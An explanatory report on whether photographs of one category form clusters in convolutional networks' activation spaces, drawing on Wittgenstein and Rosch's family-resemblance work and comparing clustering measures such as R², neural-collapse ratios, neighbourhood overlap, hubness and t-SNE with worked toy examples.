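# Do images of the same category share visual features? Category clusters in convolutional networks and what they show

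## What would it mean for images of one category to share visual features?

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across an image, layer after layer. It is best known for recognising what a photograph shows. The network takes in a grid of pixel values, turns it into a series of long lists of numbers, and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as tabby cat or sports car. Two photographs of cats often produce similar lists even when they have almost no pixels in common, while a photograph of a car produces a rather different one. Researchers say that the cats form a cluster.

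It is less obvious what the clustered images have in common. They might all share one visual feature, such as a pointed ear, or each might resemble only some of the others in some respect. Their similarity might also come more from the labels people gave the training images than from anything visible in them. Philosophers and psychologists debated a version of this problem for human categories long before anyone could ask it about a network, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

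### How an image becomes a point

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It takes the outputs of several units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to give its own output. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) explains that each unit in a convolutional layer applies the same local filter as its neighbours, but to a different patch. A filter that responds to a vertical edge therefore responds to it anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses, so its units can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. A feature here is a visual property to which a unit or a combination of units responds.

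The filters come from training, in which a procedure repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct label for each image and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network of Krizhevsky and colleagues had 60 million adjustable numbers and five convolutional layers. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. On new photographs, its highest-scoring class was wrong 39.7% of the time, which was a large improvement in 2012, though poor by later standards. Most studies of category clusters examine a pretrained network, meaning one that has already gone through such training, and do not train it further.

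These studies use ImageNet, which limits their findings about categories mostly to artefacts and animals. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the lowest branches of a hierarchy with 860 broader categories above them, and 95% of its images show artefacts or animals, in a ratio of about 55 to 45.

An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of outputs from every unit in that layer when the network processes the image. In the layer just before the category scores, the vector has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2, two widely used convolutional networks. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the image is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each number. Each layer has its own activation space, and the same photographs may be scattered in an early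 layer's space and tightly grouped in a late layer's.

Points cluster when they lie closer to one another than to the points around them. Two common measures of closeness are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used Euclidean distance and showed, for each of five test photographs, the training photographs whose vectors in the last hidden layer lay nearest. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars. In both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, distances within a category were smaller than distances between categories, and cats lay closer to dogs than either did to cars.

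### What members of a category have in common

According to the oldest answer, which philosophers call the classical theory of concepts, a category has conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The stock example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), is a bachelor, defined as an unmarried man. If visual categories worked like this, some feature or fixed set of features would appear in every picture of a cat and in no other picture, and the task would be to find the unit that responds to it.

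But after centuries of effort, philosophers agree on very few definitions. The theory also does not explain typicality, the fact that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. People call an apple a more typical fruit than a plum and are quicker to confirm that it is a fruit, even though both meet the definition equally well.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a different account in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using games as his example. He argued that board games, card games and ball games resemble one another in many ways, but no single feature is common to all of them. Patience has no competing players, a child throwing a ball at a wall neither wins nor loses, and the skill in chess is unlike the skill in tennis. He called the overlapping similarities among games family resemblances, because relatives resemble one another in the same way, through traits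 such as build, eye colour and gait. He compared a concept to a spun thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

Wittgenstein considered the objection that the members of a category do have something in common, namely that each has at least one of the features. He called this playing with words, since one might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. A classifier's output unit for "cat" may respond to any one of several features in this way, so a unit that is active for every cat is not by itself evidence that every cat photograph contains the same visible thing.

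Wittgenstein illustrated family resemblance with examples, and Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found a way to measure it. They described a family resemblance as a set of items of the form AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares at least one element with another but few or no elements are common to all. They then asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of 120 everyday things, 20 from each of six categories (furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable, clothing), chosen to range from excellent examples to poor ones. Each student had a minute and a half per item, and 20 students described each item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that plainly applied to them but that students had listed only for other items.

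In four of the six categories, exactly one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category, so they did little to define it. For example, "you eat it" applies to every fruit on the list, but also to many foods that aren't fruit. Most attributes applied to only some members of a category.

Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute one point for every item in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and added up the points for each item's attributes to get its family resemblance score. The ranking by this score closely matched other people's ranking of the items by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Chairs and cars seem to be good examples of their categories because many other members share their attributes.

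The same data may explain why definitions look so plausible. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only 2. For clothing the figures were 21 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of a car, a truck and a bus will be sure that vehicles have plenty in common, even after failing to name anything they all share. Rosch and Mervis called this the illusion of common elements. Anyone who judges a network's clusters from a few of their most central images could make the same mistake.

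These correlations don't show what causes what, so they also built categories from strings of letters, with no letter occurring in all six strings of a set. Overlap alone was enough to make some strings better examples of their set. In one version, students made an average of 2.8 errors learning the strings that overlapped most with the rest of their set and 5.5 learning those that overlapped least. After practice, the students still recognised the high-overlap strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692).

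I would not carry the attribute lists over to images without some caution, and neither the philosophy nor the psychology requires it.

The students worked from words, and much of what they listed, such as what a thing is for, does not show in a photograph. A visual property without a common name would not have appeared on their lists. Rosch and Mervis acknowledged that discrete attributes may be "an analytic myth". Another of their experiments is closer to the case of images because it used pictures, 15 each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Many more attributes were common to all members of a category in this experiment. Attributes shared by only some members still predicted typicality, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

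The prototype account builds on these results. On this view, something belongs to a category if it has enough of the properties that members tend to have, and people categorise a new thing by comparing it with a summary of the category, its prototype. A prototype is one way to use family resemblance, the pattern of features across members, to sort new cases. The idea applies easily to activation space, where the obvious summary is an average. Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, took the mean of each feature over a category's typical members only, and also included the feature's spread and a weight for its importance to the category.

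Psychologists have since proposed that people also compare new things with remembered examples and reason from informal theories about what makes a thing what it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a gradual acceptance that people use prototypes, examples and theories on different occasions.

### Broad and narrow categories

Members of a narrow category tend to have more in common than members of a broad one. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) distinguished superordinate categories such as furniture, basic-level categories such as chair, and subordinate categories such as kitchen chair. They had people list attributes for 90 category names across the three levels, and counted those given by at least six of 20 people, with corrections by judges. Most of the increase in shared attributes came between the superordinate and basic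 levels. Furniture had none, while its basic-level categories (table, lamp and chair) averaged 7.0 and its subordinate categories 7.8. For vehicles, the counts were 1, 11.7 and 16.8.

The basic level is also the broadest at which members have similar outlines, and the broadest at which people can recognise an average of those outlines. For the broad artefact categories, seven out of ten attributes that people listed concerned function. It is therefore reasonable to expect common visual features among photographs of chairs, but much less so among photographs of furniture.

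The levels are harder to assign for animals. For the students Rosch and colleagues tested, bird was a basic category, like chair. The researchers had assumed that bird was superordinate and sparrow basic, but bird already had 14 attributes, and kinds of bird had only 16. They suspected that expertise might change which level is basic, but did not test this.

### A cluster with no common feature

A small calculation shows that clustering does not require a common feature. Take four items with two features each: AB, BC, CD and DA. Write each as a vector with a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent, in the order A, B, C, D:

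- AB = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- BC = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- CD = (0, 0, 1, 1)
- DA = (1, 0, 0, 1)

Consider four images, AB, BC, CD and DA, each named for the two visual features it has. No feature belongs to all four. The cosine similarity of two images is the number of features they share divided by two. Four of the six pairs, such as AB and BC, share one feature and score 0.5. The other two pairs, such as AB and CD, share none and score 0, so the mean is 0.33. An outsider with two other features, EF, scores 0 with all four images. The four cluster because they are more similar on average to one another than to EF, although AB is no more similar to CD than it is to EF.

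The prototype of this family is the average vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each member has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, and EF has a similarity of 0. The average has every feature at half strength and matches no actual member, so a well-defined centre doesn't prove that the members share a feature either.

The tightness of a cluster also doesn't show whether its members all share a feature. If all four items are given an extra feature X, their mean similarity rises to 0.56. But the family ABC, BCD, CDA, DAB has a higher mean similarity, 0.67, even though it has no common feature, since each feature is missing from one member.

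Items in a category can also overlap too little to form a compact group. In an open chain of the form AB, BC, CD, DE and so on, the mean similarity over all pairs is one divided by the number of items, which is 0.25 for four items and 0.05 for twenty. Such a chain is still a family in Wittgenstein's sense. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) describes a method that finds such chains. The method links each item to the near neighbours that resemble it strongly enough, then counts all items connected by links as one cluster. A category can therefore pass a test based on neighbours even if it fails one based on average distance. The result depends on how strong a resemblance has to be. On points arranged in two spirals, the method found six clusters at a threshold of 0.70 and the correct two at 0.60.

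### Three separate claims

The statement that images of a category share visual features runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

One meaning is that images of the category produce patterns of activity in a network that are closer to one another than to those of other images. This is the easiest meaning to check, and it does not always hold. Ponde and colleagues gave their two networks photographs of rangoli, a South Asian art of geometric and floral floor patterns, which is not an ImageNet class. They compared each image's pattern of activity with the average pattern for its category. People recognise rangoli as one kind of thing, but the rangoli images differed from their average much more than images of cats, dogs or cars did from theirs.

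Another claim is that the members of a category have particular features in common, or features that overlap among them, which a person could point to. Distance alone cannot establish this, because it combines differences across hundreds or thousands of coordinates into a single number. Varying one property at a time gives a little more information. In the study by Ponde and colleagues, sleeping and standing cats were almost equally close to the average for sleeping cats, so pose apparently matters little to the cat cluster. Photographs of Turkish roads were consistently further than photographs of Indian roads from the average for Indian roads, but the roads differed in vegetation, vehicles, markings and surroundings all at once, so the comparison does not identify the feature responsible.

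The remaining claim is that the grouping reflects what the category means, but even a tight cluster with nameable features may mislead on this point. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) examined a convolutional network trained to remove noise from images, without labels. Its vectors for ImageNet images formed clusters, and the images in a cluster clearly shared scene layout, textures and parts of objects, but they often came from different ImageNet classes. The toy family has the same weakness. An item AC would have a mean similarity of 0.5 with the four members, more than they have with one another, but these similarities don't determine whether it belongs to their category.

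People do not always classify things by appearance. Most adults, and even children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. In photographs of ordinary animals, appearance and kind rarely conflict, since things of one kind usually look alike. Rosch and colleagues observed, for example, that creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. This overlap between appearance and kind makes the order found among cats, dogs and cars hard to interpret. Cats and dogs are both animals, but they also both have fur, four legs and a face, so a network that grouped images purely by appearance would produce the same order as one that grouped them by kind.

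## How is the sharing measured?

Researchers use several numerical measures of whether the images of a category lie closer to one another than to other images, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same images. The reasons are easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that four images produce these activation vectors in it:

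- Class A: (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6)
- Class B: (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8)

Every vector has length 1, so the points lie on a quarter circle, with class A's images towards one end and class B's towards the other. The two images in each class are 0.2 apart in cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity. The two end points, one from each class, are 1.0 apart, and each is 0.4 from the other class's middle point. The two middle points, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), are only 0.04 apart.

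### Average distances

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, used an index of class separation:

R² = 1 − (average within-class distance ÷ average distance over all pairs)

Both averages include each image's distance to itself, which is 0. Class A therefore has four ordered pairs, with distances 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and an average of 0.10. Class B has the same average. The sixteen ordered pairs in the whole set average 0.28, so R² = 1 − 0.10/0.28 = 0.64. R² would be 1 if all images of a class pointed in exactly the same direction, and 0 if the classes were no tighter than the whole set.

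If all vectors have length 1 and the classes are of equal size, R² is also the share of the total variance that lies between the class means. In the example, 64% of the variance is between classes and 36% is within them. Some researchers instead report within-class variance divided by between-class variance (0.56 here), which equals 1/R² − 1 and so carries the same information. The choice of distance seems to matter little. For networks trained with the standard objective, Kornblith and colleagues got an R² of 0.35 with cosine distance and 0.34 with Euclidean distance.

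R² is an average over the whole collection, so it does not show which classes overlap. A collection could have a fairly high R² even if its cats and dogs were thoroughly mixed, as long as both were far from everything else.

### Spread around the class means

Another approach compares how widely images scatter around their class mean with how far apart the means are. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, needed such a measure to study neural collapse, the tendency of images of a class to converge on one point in the penultimate layer late in training. Their ratio, which this report calls NC1 after their name for that tendency, is:

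NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) ÷ C

C is the number of classes. Σ_W, the within-class covariance matrix, measures how much images scatter around their class means in each direction of activation space. Σ_B does the same for the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse because C class means can differ in at most C − 1 independent directions, which leaves it with no variance in the rest. Papyan and colleagues describe the full measure as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, and it reaches 0 when the classes have collapsed.

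In the example the class means are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), which differ only along one diagonal. Along that diagonal the variance of the means is 0.18 and the variance of images around their means is 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by 0.18, and then by 2, the number of classes, gives an NC1 of 0.22.

The images also have a variance of 0.02 along the other diagonal, which NC1 leaves out. This omission is small here but can be large. If the same four points are relabeled so that the two end points form one class and the two middle points the other, the class means become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), and neither class has any spread along the line that joins them. NC1 is then exactly 0, the value for complete collapse, even though one class consists of two images at right angles to each other, each activating a unit that the other does not. In a layer with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, NC1 leaves out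 at least 1,049 directions in this way.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, proposed a simpler ratio, the class-distance normalised variance. For two classes it is:

V = (variance of A + variance of B) ÷ (2 × squared distance between their means)

Variance here is the average squared distance of a class's images from their mean, counting every direction. In the original example it is 0.10 for each class, and the squared distance between the means is 0.72, so V = 0.20/1.44 = 0.14. With the ends-and-middle labels, V rises to 3.25, showing the problem that NC1 does not. For more than two classes, researchers average V over all pairs, and they can also inspect individual pairs to see which classes overlap.

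V needs no pseudoinverse, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) notes can take a lot of computation for large models. Its weakness is that it divides by the distance between two means, so one pair of means that nearly coincide can dominate the average. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) compared several of these measures layer by layer and found very large values of V in one network. They preferred the plain ratio of within-class to between-class variance, which was steadier and took less computation. With two classes of equal size, the two ratios differ only by a constant factor, here four (0.56 against 0.14).

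### Nearest neighbours

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured neighbourhood overlap rather than average distance. For each image, they found the k nearest other images and calculated the fraction with the same label. Neighbourhood overlap is the average of this fraction over all images.

With k = 1, each end point in the example has a nearest neighbour of its own class. The two middle points are each other's nearest neighbours but belong to different classes, so the overlap is 0.5. Chance is one third, because only one of the other three points has the same label. The four images looked well separated by R², but by this measure they are hardly better separated than if they were randomly mixed.

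The measures disagree because they use different distances. R² uses all of them, and more than half of the total distance between the classes comes from a single pair, the two end points. Neighbourhood overlap uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, and the two closest points in the set belong to different classes. Both results are correct, because the classes occupy different regions but touch, and the images at the border resemble the other class more than their own. R² is better for judging whether you can roughly locate an image from its class, and neighbourhood overlap is better for judging whether the most similar image will be of the same class.

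The two can also disagree in the opposite direction, as with the open chain AB, BC, CD and so on from the previous section.

Doimo and colleagues used 300 images from each of 300 ImageNet classes and set k at 30, a tenth of the class size. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.003, so even a small overlap can be well above chance. They report that their findings held over a wide range of k. Neighbourhood overlap has a ceiling because it depends on the order of the distances, not their size. Once every neighbour has the right label, the clusters can move further apart without changing the overlap.

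### Clusters found without labels

All of these measures start from the labels, but a researcher can also have an algorithm group the activation vectors without labels and then compare the groups with the classes. Doimo and colleagues estimated how densely images were packed around each point and treated the local maxima as peaks. They linked every other image to its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each chain of links ended at a peak. They then merged two peaks if the dip in density between them was too shallow to be statistically reliable.

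The usual score for such a comparison is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of images:

ARI = (pairs together in both groupings − number expected by chance) ÷ (maximum − number expected by chance)

The number expected by chance is the number of pairs that share a cluster, times the number that share a class, divided by the total number of pairs. The maximum is the average of the number that share a cluster and the number that share a class. Identical groupings score 1, random ones score about 0, and ones that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

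The result depends heavily on the algorithm. K-means clustering picks the groups whose members lie closest to their own group's average. When set to find two groups in the four-point example, it finds exactly A and B, for an ARI of 1. The summed squared distance for this grouping is 0.40, only slightly below the 0.43 for one that puts an end point by itself. An algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups joins the two middle points first, then adds one end point and leaves the other alone. Only one pair of points then shares both a cluster and a class, which is the number expected by chance, so the ARI is 0.

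A low ARI can also mean that the clusters are real but broader than the labels. If an algorithm perfectly divided 1,000 equal-sized classes into two clusters, one with 500 kinds of animal and the other with 500 kinds of artefact, its ARI against the 1,000 labels would be about 0.002.

### Linear classification

Many studies train a linear classifier on a layer's activation vectors without changing the network. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the units' activations for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If it labels new images well, the layer contains information about the classes in a form that is easy to read out, but this doesn't show that the classes form clusters.

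In the example, the rule "class A if the first number is larger" classifies all four images correctly. A straight line also separates the images at the ends from those in the middle, because the two numbers add up to 1 at the ends and 1.4 in the middle. Linear classification is therefore perfect for that labelling too, although the labelling's R² is 0.07. Linear classification can be perfect whenever the classes are separated along one direction, however widely the images scatter in the others.

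The same thing happens on a more realistic scale, such as in a layer of 1,000 units with two large classes whose means lie 10 apart. The images of each class scatter around their mean in a bell curve, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A boundary halfway between the means is five standard deviations from each, so a linear classifier makes less than one error in a million. Yet the squared distance between two images averages 2,000 within a class and 2,100 between classes, and R² computed from squared distances is 0.02. NC1 is also about 0.02, but on its scale that looks like near-complete collapse.

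High dimensions make separation even easier. In a layer with 2,048 units, a flat boundary can divide almost any 2,049 vectors into two classes in any way, even at random. A classifier's accuracy on the images used to fit it may therefore be worthless as evidence. Accuracy on new images does not establish how tight the classes are either. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with different objectives that reached 77.0% and 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but their R² values were 0.35 and 0.85, respectively.

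A somewhat stricter test assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats success on this test as a weaker form of neural collapse that does not require the spread within classes to vanish. The four points pass with their original labels because each is closer to its own class mean than to the other.

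### Categories with several clusters

A class can form tight clusters and still fail most of these tests. For example, old dial telephones might cluster at (1, 1) and smartphones at (3, 3), while another class has its two groups at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both class means are then (2, 2), so R² computed from squared distances is 0, and the class-distance normalised variance is undefined because it divides by zero. No straight line separates the classes. But neighbourhood overlap is 1 as long as each group has more than k images.

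The same effect occurs, less extremely, when class means differ. Suppose that each of 1,000 classes consists of several equally large groups of identical vectors, and that all groups are at right angles to one another. R² by cosine distance is about 0.5 with two groups per class and about 0.1 with ten, while neighbourhood overlap is 1 in both cases. An R² of 0.1 could therefore mean that each class is a shapeless cloud or that it consists of ten perfectly tight clusters.

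This matters for family resemblance, where a category may well consist of several types with no single centre. A measure based on class means assumes the prototype account, because it rates images as poorer members the further they are from a single average.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, which Doimo and colleagues trace to neuroscience, compares how two systems represent the same images. For each system, a researcher makes a table of how dissimilar every pair of images is, then correlates the two tables. The units of the two systems need not correspond, so one table can come from a network and the other from a brain, people's judgements or another layer. To test for categories, the researcher can instead construct the second table by entering a 0 for every pair from the same class and a 1 for every other pair.

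The cosine distances between the six pairs of the four points have a correlation of 0.40 with such a table for classes A and B, and −0.34 with the table for ends and middle. The positive correlation is small because of the same conflict as before, since the two closest points belong to different classes.

A single broad division between categories can produce most of the correlation between two tables of distances between images. If the network places animals far from artefacts, its table will correlate with almost any other table that separates the two, whether or not the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. An ordinary significance test is also inappropriate, because each image appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Shuffling the image labels gives a sounder comparison.

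The table below gives the values for both labellings of the four points.

| Measure | Classes A and B | Ends and middle | Perfect clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², cosine distance | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1 |
| NC1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 0.14 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand index, k-means | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Linear classification | 100% | 100% | 100% |
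| Correlation with category table | 0.40 | −0.34 | 1 |

### Hubs

The number of dimensions affects how evenly points appear in each other's nearest-neighbour lists. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point of a dataset appeared among the k nearest neighbours of the others. With 10,000 random points in three dimensions, the counts were spread fairly evenly around their average. In 100 dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appeared in a great many lists, while others, called antihubs, appeared in few or none.

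Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the effect with points drawn from a bell curve in every dimension. In a high-dimensional space, two such points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a typical point has a squared distance of 100 from the centre, so the squared distance between two typical points is about 200. A point with a squared distance of only 70 from the centre has a squared distance of about 170 from a typical point, which makes it more likely to appear in nearly every other point's list of nearest neighbours. The root cause is uneven density, which collecting more data does not remove.

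Hubs are common in the activation spaces of image networks. Without them, the 1% of images that appear most often in nearest-neighbour lists would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would appear in no list. Salvy and colleagues examined the five nearest neighbours of ImageNet photographs in VGG16, a convolutional network. They found that the top 1% appeared 12.6 times as often as the average, and that 20% of images were antihubs, meaning they appeared in no list. Doimo and colleagues found a far more extreme case in a middle layer of ResNet-152, where one image was in 75,663 of 90,000 neighbourhoods. Most of the hubs in that layer were very simple pictures, such as a dot or a blob on a plain background.

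An image that appears in 84% of all neighbourhoods has the wrong label in nearly all of them, because only 299 other images share its class. According to *scikit-hubness* (2019), hubs can spread their class labels too widely, while the information from antihubs is lost. A low neighbourhood overlap may therefore be partly due to a few plain pictures near the centre of the space rather than to real mixing of the categories.

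Cosine distance, which is equivalent to projecting all points onto a sphere, helps only a little. In the datasets Salvy and colleagues tested, it lowered the average figure for the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 and the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%. A better remedy divides the distance between two images by a factor based on how far each lies from its own nearest neighbours, and repeats this until every image has the same average distance to its neighbours. The top 1% then appeared 1.7 times as often as the average, and almost no antihubs remained. This correction also evens out differences in density, so it would be a poor choice before searching for density peaks. Counting all images within a fixed radius, instead of a fixed number of neighbours, also avoids hubs, according to Radovanović and colleagues.

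### Two-dimensional plots

Papers often support a claim about clusters with a plot in which each image is a dot, coloured by class. The most popular method for making these plots is t-SNE. It converts the distances from each image to the others into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and fall off quickly with distance, on a scale set separately for each image. It then moves the dots on a plane until their affinities match the originals as closely as possible.

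Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. But clusters in a t-SNE plot don't imply well-separated clusters in the original space, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measured separation by the silhouette score, which is a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to its own, divided by the larger of the two distances. They proved that for any dataset with clusters, there is another whose silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero and for which t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots.

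The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. The four points have an average silhouette score of 0.19. Adding 100 to each of their squared distances turns them into the corners of an almost regular tetrahedron, with a score of 0.003. Both sets of points have the same possible t-SNE plots. Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, so this case is not unusual. Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point can destroy the clusters in a plot, and that t-SNE often places extreme outliers inside a cluster.

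The distances between clusters in these plots are no more reliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that researchers commonly interpret them, despite repeated warnings about t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method. A plot that places cats near dogs and far from cars is therefore weak evidence that the network represents cats and dogs as similar. Measuring that similarity requires the original activation vectors.

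### Controls

None of the measures has a fixed value above which a category counts as a cluster. A result means something only in comparison with what the same measure gives when the supposed cause of the clustering is absent. Four comparisons matter most:

- Shuffled labels. Reassigning the labels at random shows what the measure gives by chance, which is not always zero. There are three ways to divide the four points into two pairs, and their R² values are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, an average of 0.33. In general, with classes of equal size, chance R² is the number of classes minus one, divided by the number of images minus one. For 1,000 classes it is 0.10 with ten images per class and 0.001 with a thousand.
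- Raw pixels. Photographs of one category may resemble each other before any network processes them, for example because most of them have a blue background. Computing the measure on the pixel values gives the starting point, and only the difference from it can be the network's doing. Doimo and colleagues included the pixels in their analysis as the input layer.
- An untrained network. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still applies local filters and pools their responses over neighbouring patches. If its activation vectors cluster by category, the architecture is at least partly responsible. The untrained network should have the same design as the trained one, and the comparison should use the same layer, since the number of units affects both hubs and linear classification.
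- Images not used in training. A network may gather its training images into tight groups simply because it has learned their labels. Papyan and colleagues computed NC1 on training images, and so did Kornblith and colleagues with R². Galanti and colleagues proved that a low class-distance normalised variance should carry over to new images of the same classes, but only if the training set is large enough. The four points show what can go wrong when it isn't. All of them are nearest to their own class mean, but if each point in turn is left out when its class mean is computed, both middle points end up nearer to the wrong class.

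## How much do images of a category have in common before a network learns anything?

Researchers have estimated how much photographs of a category resemble one another without using a trained network. They have compared the photographs using hand-designed descriptors, which are fixed formulas for summarising an image, and networks whose weights are still random.

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (2011), Deselaers and Ferrari applied such descriptors to 9,353,897 images in 14,791 categories, a year before Krizhevsky and colleagues published their network. ImageNet takes its category hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and a broad category contains all the images in the narrower categories below it.

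Their main descriptor was GIST, which summarises the layout of a whole image. It divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly coarse and fine edges of different orientations appear in each cell. With 20 combinations of coarseness and orientation and three colour channels, that gives 16 × 20 × 3 = 960 numbers per image. GIST contains no filter for ears or wheels and uses no labels.

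### How much the images of a category vary

Deselaers and Ferrari defined the visual scale of a category as the average squared distance between its images' descriptors and the mean of those descriptors. The average scale fell steadily from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. It was 0.25 at depth 3, where categories are as broad as chordates (roughly, animals with backbones), and 0.20 at depth 12, where they are about as narrow as Chihuahuas or minivans. By this measure, the narrow categories were still 80% as varied as the broad ones, on average.

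Part of the remaining variation came from the objects' surroundings. ImageNet supplied a box marking where the object was for 141,731 images in 548 categories. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped these images to the box, the average scale fell from 0.27 at depth 3 to 0.18 at depth 12, a drop of a third, compared with a fifth for the uncropped images. The comparison is a little rough because the cropped images cover far fewer categories.

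They also picked a prototype for each category with at least 100 images, using the real photograph closest to the category's mean. Its score is the average squared distance from it to all images of the category, so a low score means that one picture represents the category well. Rift valley scored best (0.13), followed by Atlantic manta, frigate, pond-skater, fungus gnat and the fossil ape *Sivapithecus* (0.15 each). Most photographs of rift valleys show grass under sky, and most of mantas show a large dark shape under water. The worst scores were for grate (0.82), grating (0.72), serape and Venetian blind (0.71 each), twill (0.70) and shot tower (0.68).

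These scores also put limits on each category's visual scale. A prototype's score must lie between the category's scale and twice that scale. The upper limit holds because a randomly chosen member would score exactly twice the scale on average. Grates therefore have a scale of at least 0.41, well above the average for even the broad categories at depth 3, while rift valleys have a scale of at most 0.13.

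Deselaers and Ferrari pointed out that the worst categories are artefacts defined by their function. The grate category includes very different objects, and a serape, a kind of shawl, may lie flat or hang from someone's shoulders. This fits Rosch and colleagues' finding that most attributes people list for broad artefact categories concern function, which a photograph may not show. But function can't be the whole explanation, since twill is a fabric defined by its weave. Five of the six worst categories consist of bars, slats or patterned cloth. GIST responds strongly to repeated edges, so tilting a Venetian blind could change its descriptor a great deal. GIST may therefore exaggerate how varied these categories are.

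For basic-level categories such as cat and bus, the prototype was a recognisable example. The prototype for the whole of ImageNet was a plain grey texture, close to the average of all the images but not recognisable as anything in particular.

### Visual distance and semantic distance

A further question is whether categories that are closer in meaning also look more alike. To answer it, Deselaers and Ferrari needed a number for closeness in meaning, and they used the Jiang-Conrath distance:

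D(S, T) = 2 log p(A) − log p(S) − log p(T)

Here p(S) is the share of all images that belong to category S, and A is the narrowest category that contains both S and T. The distance is small when A is hardly larger than S and T. Carnivores and primates are 3.87 apart, while carnivores and fish, which share only the broader category of vertebrates, are 9.04 apart.

Suppose that two categories each hold 1% of the images. If the narrowest category containing both holds 10%, the formula gives a distance of 4.6, using natural logarithms. If only the whole collection contains both, the distance is 9.2. But it is also 9.2 for two categories that each hold 0.01% of the images and whose narrowest shared category holds 1%. The distance therefore depends partly on how many photographs ImageNet holds of each category, not only on what the categories mean.

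They measured the visual distance between two categories as the average squared distance from the mean descriptor of one category to the images of the other. They left out pairs in which one category contains the other, since such pairs share images.

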